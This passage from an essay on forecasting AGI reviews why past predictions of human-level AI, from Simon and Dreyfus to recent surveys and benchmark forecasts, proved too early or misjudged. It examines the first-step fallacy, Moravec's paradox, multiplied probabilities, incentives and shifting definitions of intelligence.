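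More recent forecasts of benchmark results have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the predictions of 421 people with the results at the end of 2025. Most of these people were early in their careers and expected fast progress.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
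| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Forecasters made larger errors on questions outside the benchmarks, and not all of these errors came from underrating AI. They underestimated revenue most, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. They also overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's biggest problem.

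About half of these forecasters expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. That half predicted the benchmark scores about as well as those who thought it would take longer. Accurately forecasting next year's scores is therefore little reason to trust someone more about AGI, because people can agree on the scores but disagree about what they measure.

Forecasts can also go wrong by treating one task as a whole job. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, because he expected deep learning to do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but ten years later hospitals were still hiring radiologists, who do much more than read scans.

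### Forecasts of a method

Forecasters who named both a method and a date have done worst. The Fifth Generation planners relied on parallel logical deduction. Lenat's Cyc project relied on hand-written common-sense knowledge and missed his mid-1990s deadline. Both projects built much of what they had planned, but neither produced the intelligence its planners expected.

Shannon did better with a forecast that had no date. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which each function is spread over many components and no single component does something simple and easy to describe. This fairly describes a modern neural network, though today's networks run on conventional digital chips. In 1963 he wrote that he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets within a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough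 in the study of the brain. He was right about that too. But he was also enthusiastic about heuristic programming, the approach of Simon and Newell, and nobody at the time could have known which of his remarks to act on.

Researchers are still more willing to predict when AGI will arrive than to say how it will be built. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had published on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Yet 52.4% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% were sure that current methods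 were enough.

In total, 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% of the sample must have said this and also said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Those among them who think AGI is still to come are predicting that someone will find the missing idea and make it work by about 2031. The poll is too small to represent the field.

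## Why forecasts of a path to AGI have erred

By most definitions of AGI, every predicted arrival date that has passed was too early. Critics have blamed faulty reasoning, a poor sense of which tasks are difficult, incomplete plans, the rewards for naming an early date, and changes in what counts as intelligence. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but some have much better evidence than others.

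### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Dreyfus (1965) made the earliest detailed case against the forecasters' reasoning in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. In game playing, problem solving and translation, he found that researchers had succeeded early on simple tasks, predicted rapid progress, and then met unexpected difficulties. Pattern recognition, the fourth area he examined, had produced no easy early successes, but predictions there had failed too. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

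Machine translation was his clearest case. In 1954 Anthony Oettinger produced the first mechanical dictionary, which translated one word at a time. Over the next ten years, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation research. But many words have several translations, and programs could not use the context to choose between them. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said researchers had been optimistic early on because they quickly solved many problems, without realising that these were the simplest ones and that the "few" left over were very hard. In 1966 a committee under John Pierce reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation, and the government cut most of the funding.

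Bar-Hillel called this kind of mistake the first-step fallacy. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's 2012 definition of it as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their first programs, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus had pointed out in 1965 that, by this reasoning, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon.

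The comparison works only if there is a gap between the treetop and the moon. Dreyfus thought there was one, because people process information in ways that a step-by-step program can't. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece, because his peripheral awareness of the whole board draws him to that area. He starts counting out moves only after that, and counting out moves was all the programs could do. Dreyfus therefore classed translating natural language as out of reach for digital computers, and chess and Go as nearly so.

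This classification is the weakest part of Dreyfus's argument. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, complained that a beginner could write some of the programs Dreyfus had called impossible. In 1967 a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT had beaten Dreyfus. Wollowski (2024), in the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, judged that neural networks outperformed people in all of Dreyfus's four areas except problem solving. AI systems have since solved research problems in mathematics.

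Deep Blue won at chess largely by searching through possible moves, so the chess programs of the 1950s had been first steps toward it. Translation improved greatly only after researchers replaced dictionaries and hand-written rules with models that learned from translated texts, so the early success in translation contributed little to the later progress. In 1965 nobody could have used the early results to tell these two cases apart. The fallacy is to assume that progress will be continuous, but Dreyfus was also wrong to be so sure of where the early methods would stop making progress.

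The gains since 2020 partly escape his criticism. They are more than a first step, because one general method has improved at language, code, mathematics and unfamiliar games. But steady progress alone doesn't show that the method can go all the way. A man who climbs a tree at one metre a minute can predict his height accurately until he reaches the top, but he can't tell from his pace whether climbing will cover the rest of the distance. Progress on abilities that critics had thought beyond the method's reach is better evidence. There has been a good deal of it in abstraction and mathematics, but very little in lasting learning after deployment. Forecasters therefore have more evidence than Simon had in 1957, but they still can't assume that the remaining problems resemble the solved ones.

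### Misjudged difficulty

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes four mistaken assumptions that she thinks make researchers overconfident:

- Narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. This is the first-step fallacy, and she finds it in IBM's description of its Watson system as a first step into a new era of computing.
- Tasks that people find easy are easy for machines, and tasks that people find hard are hard for machines.
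- Words for human abilities also describe what programs do. She extends McDermott's complaint about names to tests. A system can beat people on a "reading comprehension" test by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions, and headlines then announce that computers read better than people.
- Intelligence is all in the brain, so a computer with the brain's capacity and the right software would have it. Mitchell cites research suggesting that human thought also depends on the body, the emotions and social life.

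The second assumption is wrong because of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. His explanation was that perception and movement had evolved over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning was a thin, recent addition. People use the older skills unconsciously, so they don't notice how much work these involve.

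Researchers who judge a task's difficulty by how much conscious effort it takes people will expect a machine that can play chess to clear a table soon afterwards. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a deep-learning researcher, suggested that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, either now or in the near future. But a driver needs less than a second to see that a pedestrian is about to step into the road, and this sort of judgement has been hard to automate. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year, but they didn't appear.

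Surveys provide evidence that is less anecdotal. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected AI to fold laundry about thirty years before it could win the Putnam mathematics competition. AI reached the Putnam milestone decades earlier than they expected, and it missed their date for folding laundry.

Moravec's paradox is less reliable as a guide to what will come next. In 2021 Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation and walking down a crowded sidewalk among the easy things that are hardest for machines. ChatGPT, released the following year, could carry on a conversation. People have recorded trillions of words of language but very little of what their muscles do, so the supply of training data may explain the pattern as well as evolution does. People are also more likely to remember tasks that fit the paradox than the many that are easy or hard for both people and machines.

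Misjudging the difficulty of individual abilities can make AGI forecasts too early, even if the errors average out. Forecasters predicted dates for Go and olympiad mathematics that were much too late, but AGI needs every ability on the list, so its date depends on the slowest one. Suppose a forecaster expects two abilities to take ten years each, and one takes five years and the other fifteen. His forecasts were right on average, but an AGI that needs both abilities arrives five years later than he expected.

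### Unlisted requirements

The more advances a plan for AGI requires, the easier it is to overestimate its chance of success. Suppose a plan needs five advances, each 70% likely within ten years. If they are independent, the chance of getting all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Someone who considers the advances one at a time may well think the plan will probably succeed, because each advance is likely.

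The effect on dates is just as large. If each of the five missing advances is equally likely to arrive in any given year and has an even chance of arriving within six years, the chance that all five have arrived doesn't reach 50% until about year 17. If the plan also needs three unlisted advances with the same odds, the chance of success within ten years falls to 6%.

People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all go right. In a 1973 experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, most people preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red to betting on one red marble from a bag that was half red. The single draw was slightly more likely to win, at 50% against 48%. The experiment didn't study AI forecasters, but the history of AI has cases that fit. Builders of expert systems in the 1980s asked specialists for the rules they followed. Mitchell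 explains that the specialists also relied on common sense they weren't aware of using, so the programs lacked it and often failed in new situations.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used the multiplication method for a forecast of their own. By transformative AGI they meant something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They listed ten conditions:

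| What must happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% |
| The cost of running an AGI falls below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots on a large scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a long delay | 90% |
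| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies the probabilities of ten necessary events and gets 0.4%. The estimate is this low in large part because the paper's definition excludes an AGI that is expensive or can't do physical work. The paper puts the chance that researchers will find the algorithms at 60%, so its forecast is compatible with people soon discovering the ingredients of AGI.

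Critics objected that the steps are correlated, which can greatly raise the chance of achieving all of them. In the example with five advances, suppose that AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each advance has a 95% chance if the research is easy and a 45% chance if it is hard. Each is still 70% likely overall, but the chance of getting all five rises from 17% to 40%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered this by saying that each of their probabilities assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. Without that assumption, their figure for chips and power would have been far below 46%. Multiplying such conditional probabilities is legitimate, because the probability of A and B is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. But the forecaster has to imagine a world where the earlier steps have succeeded. If AGIs already learned faster than people and cost less than $25 an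 hour, they could help design the robots and the chip factories, and investors would be eager to pay for both. Someone who put each of the first five steps at 80% and left the other estimates unchanged would get 12% overall, about thirty times the published figure.

There may also be several routes to the same goal. If three independent plans each have a 17% chance of success, there is a 42% chance that at least one succeeds. Real plans share requirements such as chips, so having several helps less than this. The first condition in the table covers many routes because it allows any kind of algorithm. The second is less clearly necessary, because developers can already train a system on the experience of many copies at once, so it might master a job quickly even if each copy learned more slowly than a person.

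Splitting an event into many stages can also push the estimate down, because people rarely give any stage a probability as high as 97%. If a forecaster divides each of the five advances into two halves and gives each half 70%, the combined probability falls from 17% to 3%, although the advances are the same. The forecaster would have to give each half 84% to keep the total at 17%. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance of the nomination, which he won the next year.

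Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged this risk and explained why they thought they had avoided it. Still, a result that can change thirtyfold with fairly modest changes to its inputs is not much use as an estimate. The method is more useful for explaining how every part of a plan can look close while the whole is still far off.

### Selection and incentives

People who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it and to publish a date. Among the forecasts that AI Impacts sorted by occupation, AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to name a date 10 to 25 years ahead. This could be because optimists choose to enter the field, or because AGI researchers know more.

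Optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and they can do so long before anyone can check them. Forecasts can also gain support when people publicise successes but not failures. Dreyfus, who was hostile to AI research, gave an example from chess. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon announced a chess program that still had bugs. A year later the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that such machines could match the moves of master games into the middle game. In October 1960 the program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus complained that its makers never reported these difficulties, and that Simon's next article gave the impression that the chess prediction was almost fulfilled.

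Little of the evidence goes beyond anecdotes, and most of what does comes from other fields. In a study of 284 political experts, published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that those most in demand with the media were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. Some evidence from AI suggests that money alone doesn't explain early forecasts. If it did, the 1980s boom should have produced many of them, but Muehlhauser found hardly any forecasts of human-level AI from those years. Academic researchers, who gain less from predicting early dates than companies do, have also brought their forecasts forward in recent surveys. And Sanders worked at OpenAI when he and Allyn-Feuer published their estimate of less than 1%.

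Scepticism has been rewarded too. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Ben Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who even talked about building real thinking machines seemed like "a nutcase". A researcher who expected AGI soon had good reason to keep quiet about it, so the published forecasts from those years may be more cautious than researchers' private beliefs. A sceptic can also win readers by saying that AGI will not come soon, and nobody can prove that forecast wrong if it gives no date.

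Forecasters and AI companies also share social circles and incentives, which Sarma and colleagues warn can lead them to make the same errors. Similar dates from five laboratories are weaker evidence than five independent estimates would be.

Incentives can even make a forecast more accurate. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that his law about the growth in the number of transistors on a chip had become more or less self-fulfilling, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon similarly help raise money for computation. They will tend to come true if computation is what AGI lacks, but are much less likely to if it requires an idea that nobody has had yet.

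### Moving targets

Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after every advance, so that machines that played chess or Go, or held a conversation, still fell on the machine side. This makes old forecasts look worse, because a forecaster who expected intelligent machines by a certain date may have had chess in mind, but by the time a machine played chess well, people no longer counted chess as intelligence.

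Whether a forecast was too early or too late can depend on how AGI is defined. In 2008 Shane Legg wrote that machines would pass human-level AI in the mid-2020s, which Mitchell lists among her examples of optimism. Legg was too cautious by Agüera y Arcas's definition, which the first large language models already met. Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, uses a definition by which AGI was still two or three years away in October 2026, so by that standard Legg's date was too early.

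Redrawing the boundary of what counts as intelligence is sometimes fair. People took chess as a sign of general intelligence partly because they could not imagine how else a machine would play it well. They had good reason to stop when Deep Blue played it well and could do almost nothing else. But redefining intelligence doesn't excuse errors in forecasts with fixed criteria, such as Simon and Newell's prediction of a computer chess champion, which came true about thirty years late.

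Musser argues that the leading AI companies are now trying to erase the boundary instead. A looser definition makes a new forecast look better, since AGI arrives sooner if a company leaves out physical work or counts only tasks done on a computer. But Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean what he would call superintelligence, or use it when they are really asking whether a machine is conscious. Forecasters can avoid both problems by writing down the criteria in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did for their bet.

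### What past error implies now

The simplest argument from this history is that nobody should believe forecasts of imminent AGI now, because people have been making them since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala found that the failed forecasts looked much like the rest, which gives this argument some support.

One can estimate the chance of achieving AGI without relying on experts, using only how long people have been trying. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of success in the next m years, after n years without success, at m/(n + m + 1). Seventy years after the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, this gives 10/81, or about 12%, for the next ten years. In 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy used a more careful version and got a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036. The simple rule counts every year equally, although far more people, money and computation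 go into AI now than in 1956.

The main reply is that today's forecasts rest on measured trends, while Simon extrapolated from a handful of programs. Sarma and colleagues rate growth in computation and investment as highly robust signals, and the continuation of scaling laws as a moderately robust one. They caution that computation is necessary but not sufficient for AGI, and that investors can be wrong.

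Some earlier forecasters also measured trends. In 1988 Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power and expected a supercomputer to match the human brain by about 2010. Supercomputers reached his estimate of the brain's capacity before then, but they didn't have human-level intelligence. Current forecasters have the advantage of measuring what systems can do as well as how much computation they use.

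These measurements also have weaknesses. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's results. A trend also can't give a date for AGI unless someone knows what level would be enough. Sarma and colleagues note that a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. Measured trends are a good reason to take current forecasts more seriously than Simon's, but they are better evidence about the next two years of benchmark scores than about AGI.

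Even if every past forecast of AGI had been too early, that would not show that the next one is too early. Every forecast that comes due before AGI arrives will have failed, whether AGI is near or far off. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030 in one world and in 2130 in another, and researchers in both have predicted the same dates since 1957. In 2026 the two records of failed forecasts are identical, so nobody could use them to work out which of the two worlds they live in.

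Powered flight had a similar record until it succeeded. In October 1903, after Samuel Langley's aircraft crashed into the Potomac, the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later.

Past failures show that many forecasters had no reliable way to tell how far away AGI was. If someone has said "twenty years" every year since 1960, hearing it again gives a listener no new information, so the listener should rely on other evidence, such as measured trends and the abilities still missing. But the forecaster's record is no reason to think that AGI is more than twenty years away.
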